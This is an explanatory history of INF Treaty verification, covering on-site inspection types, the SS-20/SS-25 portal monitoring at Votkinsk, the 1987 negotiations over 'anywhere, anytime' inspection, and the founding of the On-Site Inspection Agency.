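# Verifying the INF Treaty: on-site inspections and continuous monitoring of missile plants

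## What the INF Treaty banned and what inspectors had to check

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987. The treaty gave them three years from its entry into force to get rid of the missiles, and the two countries eliminated 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. Each country sent inspectors to the other's bases, depots and factories to check compliance.

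The dispute behind the treaty began in the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union started replacing older missiles with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometers. NATO responded in 1979, according to the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty*, an official edition of the text with a short history. It decided to offer Moscow arms control talks and, from December 1983, to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe. The treaty removed the missiles on both sides.

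### The banned missiles

The treaty defined the banned missiles by range, regardless of what they carried, so a conventional missile that flew 800 kilometers was as illegal as a nuclear one. For a new type of ballistic missile, range meant the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. For a new type of cruise missile, which flies like an unmanned aircraft, it meant the distance the missile could fly before running out of fuel. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from aircraft or ships, or ground-based missiles built only to intercept other missiles or aircraft.

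The treaty did not cover nuclear warheads. The owner of a missile could remove the nuclear device and the guidance parts before destroying the rest, and Richter points out in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the treaty had no provisions for counting or dismantling warheads. This made the inspectors' work easier, because they had to recognize large metal objects by length, diameter and weight and did not need to learn anything about the design of a bomb.

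*INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), by the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA), gives the final count by type. OSIA was the part of the US Defense Department that carried out American inspections and escorted Soviet inspectors.

| Country | Missile | Kind | Number eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | SS-20 | Intermediate-range ballistic | 654 |
| Soviet Union | SS-4 | Intermediate-range ballistic | 149 |
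| Soviet Union | SS-5 | Intermediate-range ballistic | 6 |
| Soviet Union | SSC-X-4 | Cruise, tested but never deployed | 80 |
| Soviet Union | SS-12 | Shorter-range ballistic | 718 |
| Soviet Union | SS-23 | Shorter-range ballistic | 239 |
| United States | Pershing II | Intermediate-range ballistic | 234 |
| United States | BGM-109G | Intermediate-range cruise | 443 |
| United States | Pershing IA | Shorter-range ballistic | 169 |

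The treaty also named the Pershing IB, an American missile that had been tested but never deployed. None existed by June 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Treaty Mission*.

The three-year deadline applied to intermediate-range missiles, those that flew more than 1,000 kilometers. Both countries had to eliminate shorter-range missiles within 18 months. They also had to eliminate launchers, transporter vehicles, training missiles and the special shelters at the bases. From the first day, neither country could produce or flight-test any missile in the banned ranges, and this ban had no end date. Inspectors therefore had to track each side's declared stock until it reached zero, then look for signs that either side was rebuilding it.

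### Why satellites were not enough

Before 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance from a distance, using what diplomats call national technical means. These are a state's own remote ways of watching another, chiefly satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* lists photographic satellites, radars and electronic listening equipment, all of which operate from outside the other country's territory. The phrase first appeared in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, according to *Verification*, a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI's *The technology of verification* records that by 1961 American satellites could already photograph large areas of the Soviet Union sharply enough to pick out missile silos.

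Satellites were enough to verify the agreements of the 1970s because those agreements limited launchers, so nobody had to count missiles. The first strategic arms accords, signed in 1972, limited silos, submarines and the submarines' launch tubes. Silos are large and immobile, and a submarine spends a long time in a shipyard before it sails. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the reasoning at the time was that reconnaissance satellites could in theory detect launchers, whereas counting warheads would have required on-site inspection, which Moscow refused. A report by the Congressional Research Service (1982) warned that this arrangement would fail if a future agreement limited missiles but left their launchers standing, since a cheating state could secretly put extra missiles in the empty silos.

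Mobile missiles created another problem for the method. The launcher of an SS-20 was a heavy truck that carried the missile in a sealed canister about 19 meters long, and the crew fired the missile from that canister. A satellite might photograph the truck on one pass, but the truck could be gone by the next. Missiles in storage were an even harder problem, because they were under a roof and needed only a truck to become usable.

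The Soviet declaration of November 1987 shows how large this hidden share was. Of 826 intermediate-range missiles, 356 were away from their deployment areas, mostly in depots, as were 539 of the 926 shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had only 237 launchers for those 926 missiles, and each could hold one missile at a time, so even a perfect satellite count of launchers would have been a very poor guide to the number of missiles. American negotiators also distinguished between missiles and launchers in the talks on long-range weapons that followed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990) records that they sought numerical limits on stored missiles only for types that had flown from a mobile launcher.

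The INF Treaty still relied partly on satellites. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to hide banned items from them, with an exception for the ordinary shelters at missile bases. For up to three years, and six times a year, either country could also name one of the other's bases for road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometers, which the treaty permitted. Within six hours of the request, the owner had to open the garage roofs and park the missiles outside on their launchers, where satellites could count them, and leave them there until twelve hours after the request. Satellites could not see inside canisters or closed depots, so inspectors had to check those in person.

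### Inspections before 1988

OSIA's historian, Joseph Harahan, writes in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that the United States had proposed on-site inspection to the Soviet Union for more than thirty years, but few agreements before the late 1980s included it. A 1976 US–Soviet treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions provided for observers, but in the mid-1980s neither country had ratified it, and SIPRI described the provision as untested.

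The first working precedent was the Stockholm Document of September 1986, an agreement on military exercises among the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states. It took effect on 1 January 1987. A state that planned an exercise with more than 17,000 troops had to give 42 days' notice and invite the others to observe. A state that wanted to check for itself could send four officers, and the host could not refuse. Harahan counts only five such inspections in 1987, one of them American, while the INF Treaty allowed the two countries more than 340 inspections in its first full year.

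The INF Treaty was the first arms control agreement solely between the United States and the Soviet Union to put on-site inspection into practice. OSIA called it the first between them to include such inspection, but a 1976 treaty had already done so on paper. Soviet and American officers could also already inspect military exercises under the Stockholm Document, which other countries had signed too. INF inspectors went to missile bases and plants that had until then been secret.

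### The documents and the inspections

The treaty itself is fairly short, with 17 articles. Most of what inspectors used day to day is in three attached documents.

The data memorandum, formally a Memorandum of Understanding, lists every missile, launcher and site that the treaty covered, with maps of the sites and photographs and dimensions of the equipment. The entry for Postavy, an SS-20 base in what is now Belarus, gives its latitude and longitude to the second and lists nine missiles, nine launchers, nine canisters and nine garages. Only these declared sites were open to inspection. Both countries had to update the figures every six months. In signing, each country accepted responsibility only for the accuracy of its own data.

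The Elimination Protocol sets out how to destroy each kind of item, down to where to cut the chassis of a launcher. The Inspection Protocol covers the visits, including notice, transport, equipment and the legal immunity of inspectors. It defines the inspecting party as the state that sends inspectors and the inspected party as the state that receives them. The inspected party may have an escort accompany the inspectors throughout their stay. Some visits took place in a basing country, such as West Germany or Czechoslovakia, where one of the two powers had stationed missiles.

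The treaty's counting rules prevented either side from taking missiles apart and declaring the pieces as something else. If a ballistic missile was in separate stages (the sections of a rocket, each with its own motor), its longest stage counted as a whole missile. A launch canister for an intermediate-range missile also counted as a missile unless its owner could prove it was empty.

The treaty and its Inspection Protocol provide for five main types of inspection.

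| Type | Purpose | Largest team | Duration | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline inspection | Check that a declared site holds what its owner reported | 10 | 24 hours, plus up to 8 if the escort agrees | From 30 to 90 days after entry into force |
| Elimination inspection | Watch the destruction of missiles and equipment by the agreed method | 20 | No fixed limit | Throughout the elimination period |
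| Close-out inspection | Confirm that treaty-related activity at a site has ended | 10 | 24 hours, plus up to 8 | Within 60 days of the scheduled closure |
| Short-notice inspection | Check a current or former declared site, named only after the inspectors have landed | 10 | 24 hours, plus up to 8 | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five, then 10 for five |
| Portal monitoring | Check what leaves a missile plant that the inspectors may not enter | 30 | Continuous | For up to 13 years |

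Roland Lajoie said in *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave as OSIA's first director, that his teams could go only to the listed sites and look only for the listed equipment, not "anyplace, anytime." Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones, while Richter counts 133 and 34. The difference in the Soviet counts probably comes from three missile assembly plants that the memorandum listed but that were closed to baseline inspectors.

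Inspectors counted, measured, and wrote a factual report that both sides signed. They left the judgment about compliance to officials at home, who combined the results with satellite pictures and other intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States usually judged verification by whether it could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. This standard did not require finding every hidden missile.

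A Special Verification Commission, with members from both countries, met to settle questions about compliance and procedure.

### The SS-20 and the SS-25

Most of the counting was simple in principle, because few things look like a ballistic missile. But the banned SS-20 was hard to tell apart from the SS-25 on the outside, and both came from the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometers northeast of Moscow. The Soviet Union was still building the SS-25, a mobile missile that could reach the United States. The treaty did not ban it because its range exceeded 5,500 kilometers.

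The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* reports that the SS-20 and SS-25 had physically similar first stages. Their canisters were similar in size and weight, and so were the railcars that carried them out of the plant. The main difference was inside, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Lajoie said the SS-25's second stage was within six inches of being identical to the SS-20's.

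Taken literally, a ban on producing any stage of an SS-20 could also have covered the SS-25, which had a similar first stage. The treaty therefore let a country keep producing a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one, provided that no other stage of the permitted missile resembled another stage of the banned one. The SS-25 could keep its first stage, but its legality now depended on its second stage, which nobody could see from outside the canister.

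If the Soviet Union had wanted to keep a secret force of SS-20s, it could have gone on assembling them at Votkinsk, sealed them in SS-25 canisters and shipped them out among the legal missiles. The train would have looked the same to a satellite. American officials also considered that workers might fit an SS-20 inside a sleeve shaped like an SS-25, which might fool even an inspector who looked into the canister. Lajoie doubted that anyone would try this at the one place in the Soviet Union where thirty Americans lived permanently, but he still wanted to be able to rule it out, which is why the United States kept inspectors at the plant's gate. The Soviet Union received a matching right at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

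The resemblance also mattered at missile bases. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union to convert a former SS-20 base into an SS-25 base as long as it gave notice. American inspectors returning to such a base might again find mobile missiles in canisters, and they would have to make sure these were the permitted SS-25s rather than banned SS-20s.

### Dates

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, when Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents in Moscow, and inspections began a month later. The last declared missiles were gone by mid-May 1991. The ban was permanent, but the right to inspect lasted 13 years and ended in 2001. After that, each country again depended on its national technical means to watch for banned missiles. The United States suspended its participation on 2 February 2019, saying that a Russian cruise missile broke the treaty, which Russia denied. The American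 withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

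## How the right to inspect was negotiated

Any right American negotiators won to inspect Soviet sites would also apply to Soviet inspectors in the United States, which made it hard to decide how much access to demand. In March 1987 the United States asked for the right to inspect almost any suspicious place in the Soviet Union at short notice. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed nine months later gave each side access to declared sites and to the gates of one missile plant.

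Maynard Glitman, who headed the American delegation in Geneva from 1985 to 1988, recalled in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that his team would think of a way for the Soviets to cheat and write a rule against it, then think of a way around that rule the next day. Robert Linhard, who handled the treaty at the National Security Council, called this the "Fruit Loops problem." The American proposal had become so broad that Soviet inspectors could have demanded to enter a Kellogg's cereal factory to check for missile production, and the United States would have had to let them in.

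### The American demand of March 1987

Reagan had domestic reasons to seek extensive inspection rights. Before he became president, he had attacked the 1979 SALT II treaty on long-range weapons for its weak verification, as Time magazine recalled. His administration then raised the official standard from "adequate" to "effective" verification, which the Heritage Foundation took to mean more on-site inspection. A treaty also needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In July 1987 the national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, warned the White House chief of staff that senators would probably scrutinize verification and that the administration needed the tightest arrangements it could get. His memorandum is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*.

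Soviet leaders before Gorbachev had consistently refused such demands. When he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, the terms they reached still fell short of a ban on the missiles. Each side would keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, enough for 33 SS-20s, and would station none in Europe. *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988) contains the official American history of the talks, which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote for the Senate. By this account, the Soviet side accepted three measures in principle at Reykjavik: an exchange of data, on-site observation of the missiles' destruction, and monitoring of the remaining missiles, including on-site inspection. When American negotiators asked about details in December, their Soviet counterparts were reluctant to discuss them.

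The United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March 1987 and its verification plan on 12 March. It had held the plan back to consult its European allies, particularly West Germany, because Soviet inspectors would be visiting American bases in those countries. The plan called for an exchange of data, observation of the destruction of missiles, and short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring of declared sites. It also included short-notice inspections of suspect sites, which were undeclared places where one side thought the other might be hiding missiles.

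An administration official said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* that the inspected country would have no right to refuse, an arrangement that became known as "anywhere, anytime" inspection. Soviet inspectors could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, but the official said the United States would then ask to see KGB headquarters. The official thought the Soviets would probably not start such an exchange because they had more to lose from it. Other officials expected each country to post about 200 people permanently at six to 14 of the other's missile sites. Senator Dale Bumpers thought Congress would need to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter private American plants, though Pentagon officials disagreed. Few American officials believed that the Kremlin would accept the whole package.

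### The Soviet response

Accounts differ widely on how Moscow responded to the American proposal. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting it, and were willing to go further. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, dates the change in the Soviet position to late March 1987, when the Soviet government announced its own verification proposals, which amounted to "anytime anywhere" inspections. In April Gorbachev told George Shultz, the US secretary of state, that he wanted the most thorough verification possible.

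According to the official history in Staples, the Soviet draft treaty of 27 April included most of the American measures in some form but left out inspections of suspect sites and inspections to check the initial data. In a few places it went further than the American draft, allowing Soviet inspectors to visit training sites, test ranges, private factories and American military bases in any third country. The United States had far more bases abroad than the Soviet Union, so this last demand would have burdened the Americans much more than the Soviets. By June the American side had presented several treaty articles on verification and a detailed protocol on destruction, while the Soviet side had offered one article and some separate paragraphs, and could not explain important parts of them.

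Glitman thought the Soviet negotiators were trying to look more open than the Americans and would not have carried out some of what they offered. He was hardly neutral, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote its history for senators about to vote on the treaty. Still, the drafts exchanged in Geneva are better evidence of what the Soviet Union was ready to sign than Gorbachev's statements of principle. They show that the Soviet government had accepted inspectors but had not yet worked out where they could go.

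The two delegations also disagreed about how to limit the number of inspections. The Soviet side wanted a single quota for all inspections at declared sites. The Americans wanted separate quotas for different kinds of inspection, and no limit on inspections to check the initial data or to watch missiles being destroyed. The treaty followed the American approach.

### The retreat of August 1987

On 22 July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all the missiles worldwide, including the last 100 warheads on each side. In late August American negotiators in Geneva presented a smaller verification plan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that the United States no longer wanted to station inspectors at missile plants and wanted far fewer surprise inspections. It was unclear whether the plan kept the right to visit suspect sites. Phyllis Oakley, a State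 Department spokeswoman, said that each side could still make surprise visits to places where it suspected illegal activity, but the Heritage Foundation, writing the same week, understood the plan to allow short-notice visits only to a handful of declared sites chosen in advance.

Oakley denied that the United States had softened its position. She argued that a complete ban was easier to check than a ceiling of 100 warheads. The ceiling would have let the Soviet Union keep 33 SS-20s, along with crews to train on them and workshops to repair them. If an American satellite photographed an SS-20, analysts could have determined whether it was one of the permitted 33 only by following missiles from the factory to the base and checking places where extra ones might be stored. Under a ban, any SS-20 found after the deadline would be a violation. The ban would also end activities that could hide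 cheating. Once both sides had agreed in October to destroy everything within three years, they could prohibit production and flight tests as well, because neither had to keep a shrinking force reliable for five years.

According to Staples, American officials had already used this argument in Moscow in April and in Geneva in June, when they were trying to persuade the Soviets to give up the last 100 warheads. The administration therefore had not invented it in August to excuse a retreat.

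Others thought the United States had retreated because it was afraid of Soviet inspectors. Time reported that some officials had seen strict inspections as a way to make the Soviets reject a treaty, but that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies then objected because they feared the Soviets might agree. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, said that nobody had thought seriously about what Soviet inspections of American sites would mean. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall." Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, told the Los Angeles Times he worried that the Soviets would use inspections to acquire American technology unrelated to the treaty.

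The government's own records support both explanations. According to the history in Staples, after Gorbachev accepted a complete ban, the United States weighed the benefit of visiting suspect sites against the drawback of Soviet access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property." It decided that inspections short of "anywhere, anytime" served it better. In his January 1988 message to the Senate (Federation of American Scientists, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*), Reagan likewise said the short-notice inspections were designed partly to protect American and allied sites outside the treaty.

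The argument from a complete ban works well for the factory monitors, because a factory that may not make the missile has no legal output to count. It works less well for suspect sites. A ban makes a hidden missile easier to recognize as illegal but no easier to find, and anyone keeping an illegal stock would have put it somewhere missing from the Soviet declaration. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* admits that the treaty gave no guarantee against a hidden missile. The United States therefore probably gave up suspect-site inspections mainly out of fear of Soviet inspectors.

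The change angered conservatives. Representative Jack Kemp had made on-demand inspection of suspect sites one of his conditions for supporting a treaty, and Senator Orrin Hatch, usually a firm ally of the White House, predicted an outcry for stronger measures. Time reported that some supporters of arms control were also disappointed, because they had hoped strict inspections would set a precedent for other treaties. The Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov welcomed the change.

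### The return of portal monitoring

In August Oakley said that nobody would need to monitor the missile factories because a ban would require both sides to dismantle them. But in October, shortly before Shultz visited Moscow, the Soviet side said it intended to keep assembling the SS-25 at Votkinsk and acknowledged that the missile's first stage looked much like the SS-20's.

The Soviets proposed that American inspectors monitor the plant continuously, reviving an American idea that the United States had dropped two months before. Staples presents the proposal as a way to help verify the ban on SS-20 production. The Soviets probably also made it because accepting inspectors at the gate allowed them to keep making the SS-25.

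The United States had no missile with the same problem, but it had to offer something in return and chose Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, the former Pershing II plant, which now made stages for other missiles. The Americans could use an imaging device on every missile canister that left Votkinsk, and could have eight canisters a year opened to measure the stages inside. Nobody had yet built such a device. Glitman recalled in his ADST interview that he had suggested an X-ray machine half as a joke, and that a scientist had warned that a sufficiently powerful one "would have to cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals." The negotiators included the machine in the treaty anyway, and engineers later built it.

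Glitman said this monitoring was limited to 13 years because experts estimated that the missiles would be obsolete by then, making a hidden stock worth much less. The right could also end early. If, after the treaty's second year, 12 months passed in which neither side assembled a missile with a stage resembling a banned one, both would lose the right to monitor the other's plant. Only the Soviet Union was assembling such a missile, the SS-25, so a halt in its assembly for that long would have ended Soviet monitoring in Utah as well as American monitoring at Votkinsk. Glitman also remembered an angry 4 a.m. call from James Timbie, a State Department expert, who complained that the delegation was making it possible for inspections to end before 13 years. Timbie may have been talking about this clause.

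The American position changed as follows between March and December 1987.

| | March 1987 plan | August 1987 plan | Treaty as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles allowed | Enough for 100 warheads on each side | None | None |
| Missile plants | Permanent monitors | No permanent monitors | Permanent monitors at one plant in each country |
| Declared sites | Short-notice inspections | Far fewer short-notice inspections | A yearly quota of short-notice inspections |
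| Suspect sites | Short-notice inspections without refusal | Kept according to the State Department, dropped according to the Heritage Foundation | No right to inspect |

The speed of these last talks worried some of the people who had demanded strict verification. On 18 November Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defense, telephoned the White House to say that he might not be able to support the treaty. According to a memorandum in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, he complained of an "almost frantic negotiating climate" and cited the SS-20 and SS-25 as an example of where haste could lead to mistakes. He also complained that the Soviets had not supplied detailed data. The Soviets delivered the last of it on 2 December, six days before the signing.

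### Rules for the declared sites

With suspect sites excluded, the value of the treaty depended heavily on what inspectors could do at the declared ones. According to Staples, the Soviets at first assumed that inspectors would count the missiles their hosts showed them, while the Americans wanted inspectors to look into any building or container that could hold a missile. The Soviets also resisted short notice because they wanted time to arrange transport and prepare the site. The United States insisted on naming the site only a few hours before the inspectors arrived, so that the host would not have time to move anything. The Soviets eventually gave way on both points. In return for satisfactory inspection rules, the United States offered to let each host country fly the inspectors in its own aircraft.

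One of the last arguments in Geneva was over how small a container inspectors could open. The Soviets wanted to look inside any container big enough for the smallest stage of a Pershing, and Glitman asked for the same right for containers that could hold the smallest stage of an SS-20. His Soviet counterpart, Alexey Obukhov, first said that Soviet missiles did not have separate stages, then that nobody took them apart. Glitman pointed out that the Soviet data listed the stages and their dimensions. When he walked out with his delegation, Obukhov ran after them and agreed to the request.

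The United States also needed permission from countries that were not parties to the treaty, because Soviet inspectors would visit American bases in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany. The United States and its allies did not want these governments to negotiate directly with Moscow about an American–Soviet treaty, so the United States and the five countries made a separate agreement that allowed the inspections and set the conditions for them.

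### The effect of the original demand

Some of those involved came to believe that the officials behind "anywhere, anytime" had never wanted the proposal to succeed. A participant in the negotiations wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that a substantial part of Reagan's administration did not want an agreement within reach and argued for "deliberately unrealistic" inspections. This account fits Time's contemporary report that hard-liners hoped for a Soviet refusal, and the general expectation in March 1987 that the Kremlin would not accept the plan.

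There is less evidence about what particular officials intended. In an undated memorandum among the White House papers, Weinberger doubted that negotiators could agree on effective on-site inspection. He wrote that if the United States trusted the Soviet Union enough for such inspections to work, it would probably not need a treaty. The released parts of the memorandum show that he expected the demand for inspections to fail, but not that he made it because he expected it to fail.

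The demand also arguably won concessions, whatever the motives behind it. The Soviet draft of April 1987 broadly followed the structure of the American plan, and the Soviets later accepted short notice for inspections and searches of buildings, which they had resisted. The Americans had already proposed portal monitoring when the SS-25 problem appeared. According to the National Security Archive, Jack Matlock, then the US ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust and made the treaty possible.

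However, Gorbachev had accepted on-site inspection in principle before March 1987, at Reykjavik and in the Stockholm Document on military exercises. He had other reasons to want a treaty quickly. Savranskaya and Blanton found that in February his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged him to sign a separate agreement on these missiles if he wanted a larger one on long-range weapons before Reagan left office. The American demand probably did more to shape the detailed rules than to persuade the Soviets to let inspectors in.

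### The disputes of May 1988

After the signing, the two sides discovered they still disagreed about what some of the inspection rules meant. By May 1988 nine items were in dispute, and senators were delaying their vote on the treaty until the governments resolved them. Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, met in Geneva on 11 and 12 May to settle the disputes.

The US Army had caused at least one of the problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Announcement From Shultz Was Premature*. The United States had given the Soviets a map of an Army depot that mistakenly included a major interstate highway. The Army would have had to close the road whenever Soviet inspectors came, so it asked to redraw the boundary. The Soviets agreed, but wanted to put some buildings at one of their own bases off limits in exchange. The United States refused and withdrew its request,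 leaving the highway inside the inspection site.

The dispute over 66 centimeters concerned missiles leaving Votkinsk. American inspectors could check any shipment at least as large as the 19-meter launch canister of an SS-20. But the missile itself measured only 14.66 meters without its front section, so workers could in theory have smuggled one out in a box too small for the Americans to inspect. On 12 May the negotiators agreed on a rule to prevent this, and Shultz announced that they had settled everything. That evening the Soviets asked to reopen the question. They had apparently realized that the rule would also let the Americans see another missile, probably a new one, which was wider than the SS-20 but shorter.

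The negotiators worked through the night on a solution. The Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, an edition that includes the later agreements, contains the text. The Soviet Union promised that nothing would leave Votkinsk if it was at least as large as an SS-20 without its front section but smaller than an SS-20 canister. For this purpose both sides would treat the missile as 14.00 meters long, 66 centimeters less than the stated figure, which gave the United States a margin of safety in case the real missile was shorter than stated. The United States agreed in turn not to inspect anything smaller than the canister, so the Soviets could ship their shorter missile without showing it. Officials had to amend the document by telephone because a copy had already reached Washington.

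This promise was one of 11 points in an agreed minute dated 12 May. Another confirmed that inspectors could enter every building within the boundaries on the site maps, and that neither side could remove buildings or roads by correcting the maps. The minute also listed the missiles and stages that determined the smallest container inspectors could look into. If inspectors still had doubts about an object or a building, their hosts had to photograph it. Inspectors could also weigh and measure one example of each type of declared item. They would choose it at random from a group, normally of at least eight to 12, so that the owner could not prepare a misleading specimen. In a separate exchange of notes, the two governments confirmed that the ban also covered missiles carrying kinds of weapon not yet invented.

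The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Senate required Reagan to obtain Soviet agreement that the minute and the notes had the same force as the treaty. The Soviet government agreed in a note dated 29 May, three days before the treaty took effect.

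## Preparing the inspectors and confirming the declared inventory

The treaty allowed inspections to begin on 1 July 1988, 30 days after it took effect. American teams then had 60 days to visit about 130 Soviet sites. At the start of the year the United States had no inspectors and no agency to send them. OSIA's first 40 or so staff reported for work on 8 February, less than five months before the first team flew to Moscow.

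### Creating the agency

Planning began about a week before the treaty was signed in December 1987, when a ten-person task force moved into temporary offices in Washington. It worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. Its leader, Brigadier General Eugene Daniel, recalled in an interview for Harahan's history that he had no money and "no people for a new agency, no structure, just an operational concept."

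Daniel's task force first had to recommend whether the inspectors should work for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a civilian agency with 188 employees and a $29 million budget, or the Defense Department, which had 3.3 million people and $293 billion. The task force thought the smaller agency would probably have to borrow people from the Defense Department for up to three years. The Joint Chiefs were also uneasy about Soviet inspectors on American bases, which the task force took as another reason to choose the Defense Department. Congress later noted in *section 2595a* of the U.S. Code that the places where Americans escorted Soviet inspectors were all under the jurisdiction of the department or its contractors.

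Officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected because they wanted a larger part in carrying out the treaty. Their agencies did keep some of the work. The State Department ran the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a round-the-clock communications office that exchanged all official treaty messages with its counterpart in Moscow. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supplied the American representative on the Special Verification Commission. Questions about Soviet compliance went to committees of the National Security Council.

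Officials found it harder to decide whether the inspectors should join an existing part of the Defense Department. The Defense Nuclear Agency already had staff and supply systems, and its supporters made a strong case. But Daniel and other senior officers feared that a subordinate office would lose out on people and money, and that other departments would not know who was in charge. In January 1988 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Frank Carlucci, by then secretary of defense, decided on a separate agency, with logistical support from the Defense Nuclear Agency. Reagan ordered its creation on 15 January.

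Roland Lajoie became director on 1 February. He spoke Russian and had served as the US Army's attaché in the Soviet Union. His three deputies came from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the State Department and the FBI. The FBI deputy was responsible for counterintelligence.

Early estimates were that the whole operation would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. These figures covered field offices in the United States, Western Europe and Japan, and the work at the two missile plants. Leasing commercial aircraft would have added more than $50 million a year, which planners thought excessive, so in April the Air Force's transport command agreed to fly the teams.

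### Recruiting and rehearsing

Lajoie interviewed and chose each of the first 20 team chiefs himself. He knew there was no time for a full training program or detailed procedures, and a team inside the Soviet Union would be out of direct contact with headquarters. "Mostly, I wanted somebody whose judgment I could trust," he told Harahan. Most of the chiefs had at least 15 years of military service, spoke Russian and had commanded small units. The chiefs helped choose their deputies, linguists and missile specialists. Some recruits had served in American units that operated Pershing II or cruise missiles, so they already knew how a missile base worked.

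By mid-March the agency had found 200 inspectors and 50 escorts. Most of them took a course taught by the treaty's negotiators, Soviet specialists and senior officials. The agency was still badly short of support and logistics staff, and a normal working week was 60 to 70 hours.

Lajoie also wanted to rehearse at all 31 American sites before any Soviet inspectors arrived. As the starting date approached, two of his colonels recommended a delay, partly because several team chiefs were unavailable. Lajoie refused because the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved the treaty by 17 votes to 2 on 30 March, and he thought the full Senate might vote within weeks.

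The first rehearsal took place on 7 April at Greenham Common, a cruise missile base in England, and the last two were in June. One American team played the Soviet inspectors and spoke only Russian, while another team escorted it. The mock inspectors worked from the treaty's site diagrams and usually went over each site twice. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, one of the senior escorts, called the rehearsals one of the wisest things the agency did, because they let the Americans make their mistakes before the treaty took effect. He also learned that the agency had few resources of its own and had to persuade the Army, the Air Force and the bases to provide what an inspection needed.

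The Soviet Union held similar rehearsals at its own sites. It also repaired living quarters for the American teams at many missile bases and built new ones at six of the places where it would destroy missiles.

### The Soviet inspectorate and the technical talks

The Soviet Union gave most of the work to its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, in the Ministry of Defense in Moscow, which exchanged the treaty messages and supplied inspectors and escorts. The exception was Votkinsk, where the Ministry of Defense Industry escorted the Americans. The United States divided these tasks between the State Department and OSIA. Major General Vladimir Medvedev, who had helped prepare the final treaty documents in Geneva, headed the Soviet center. He told the Soviet military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that his inspectors were mainly senior officers with long service in missile units, along with some young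 translators. Their average age was a little over 40.

Lajoie and Medvedev led their delegations in three rounds of technical talks, in Moscow in March, Washington in April and Vienna in May 1988. They settled more than a hundred practical questions that the treaty had left open, such as how to refuel aircraft, which call signs pilots should use and how to notify each other of a team's arrival. In Moscow they agreed on standard measuring and photographic equipment, and that an inspector could carry a notebook, paper, something to write with, a flashlight and a compass. Without such agreements, an argument at an airport or a gate could easily have delayed an inspection that had to keep to a fixed timetable.

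The five Western European governments that had agreed to admit Soviet inspectors wanted to know how the teams would arrive and how intrusive the inspections would be. Lajoie briefed NATO representatives in Belgium in mid-March and returned to Europe with Carlucci in late April. A basing country could put its own officials among the escorts, so Soviet inspectors at an Italian or British base might have escorts from two governments.

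### Rules for visiting teams

The Inspection Protocol in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* required each side to hand over three lists of names within one day of the treaty taking effect: aircrew, visiting inspectors and the monitors who would live at the missile plant. No list could have more than 200 people, and all inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them.

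The other side had 20 days to respond. Plant monitors were accepted if it did not object, but visiting inspectors and aircrew needed its explicit agreement. The protocol let either side refuse any number of people without giving a reason, so to limit refusals, each had to rely on the other wanting its own list approved. A host could later have an inspector removed if it determined that the person had broken the inspection rules or had ever committed a crime in the country.

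Inspectors had many of the protections of diplomats. The host could not arrest them, search their papers or aircraft, or prosecute them unless their own government waived their immunity. They had to obey local laws and could not do business for personal profit.

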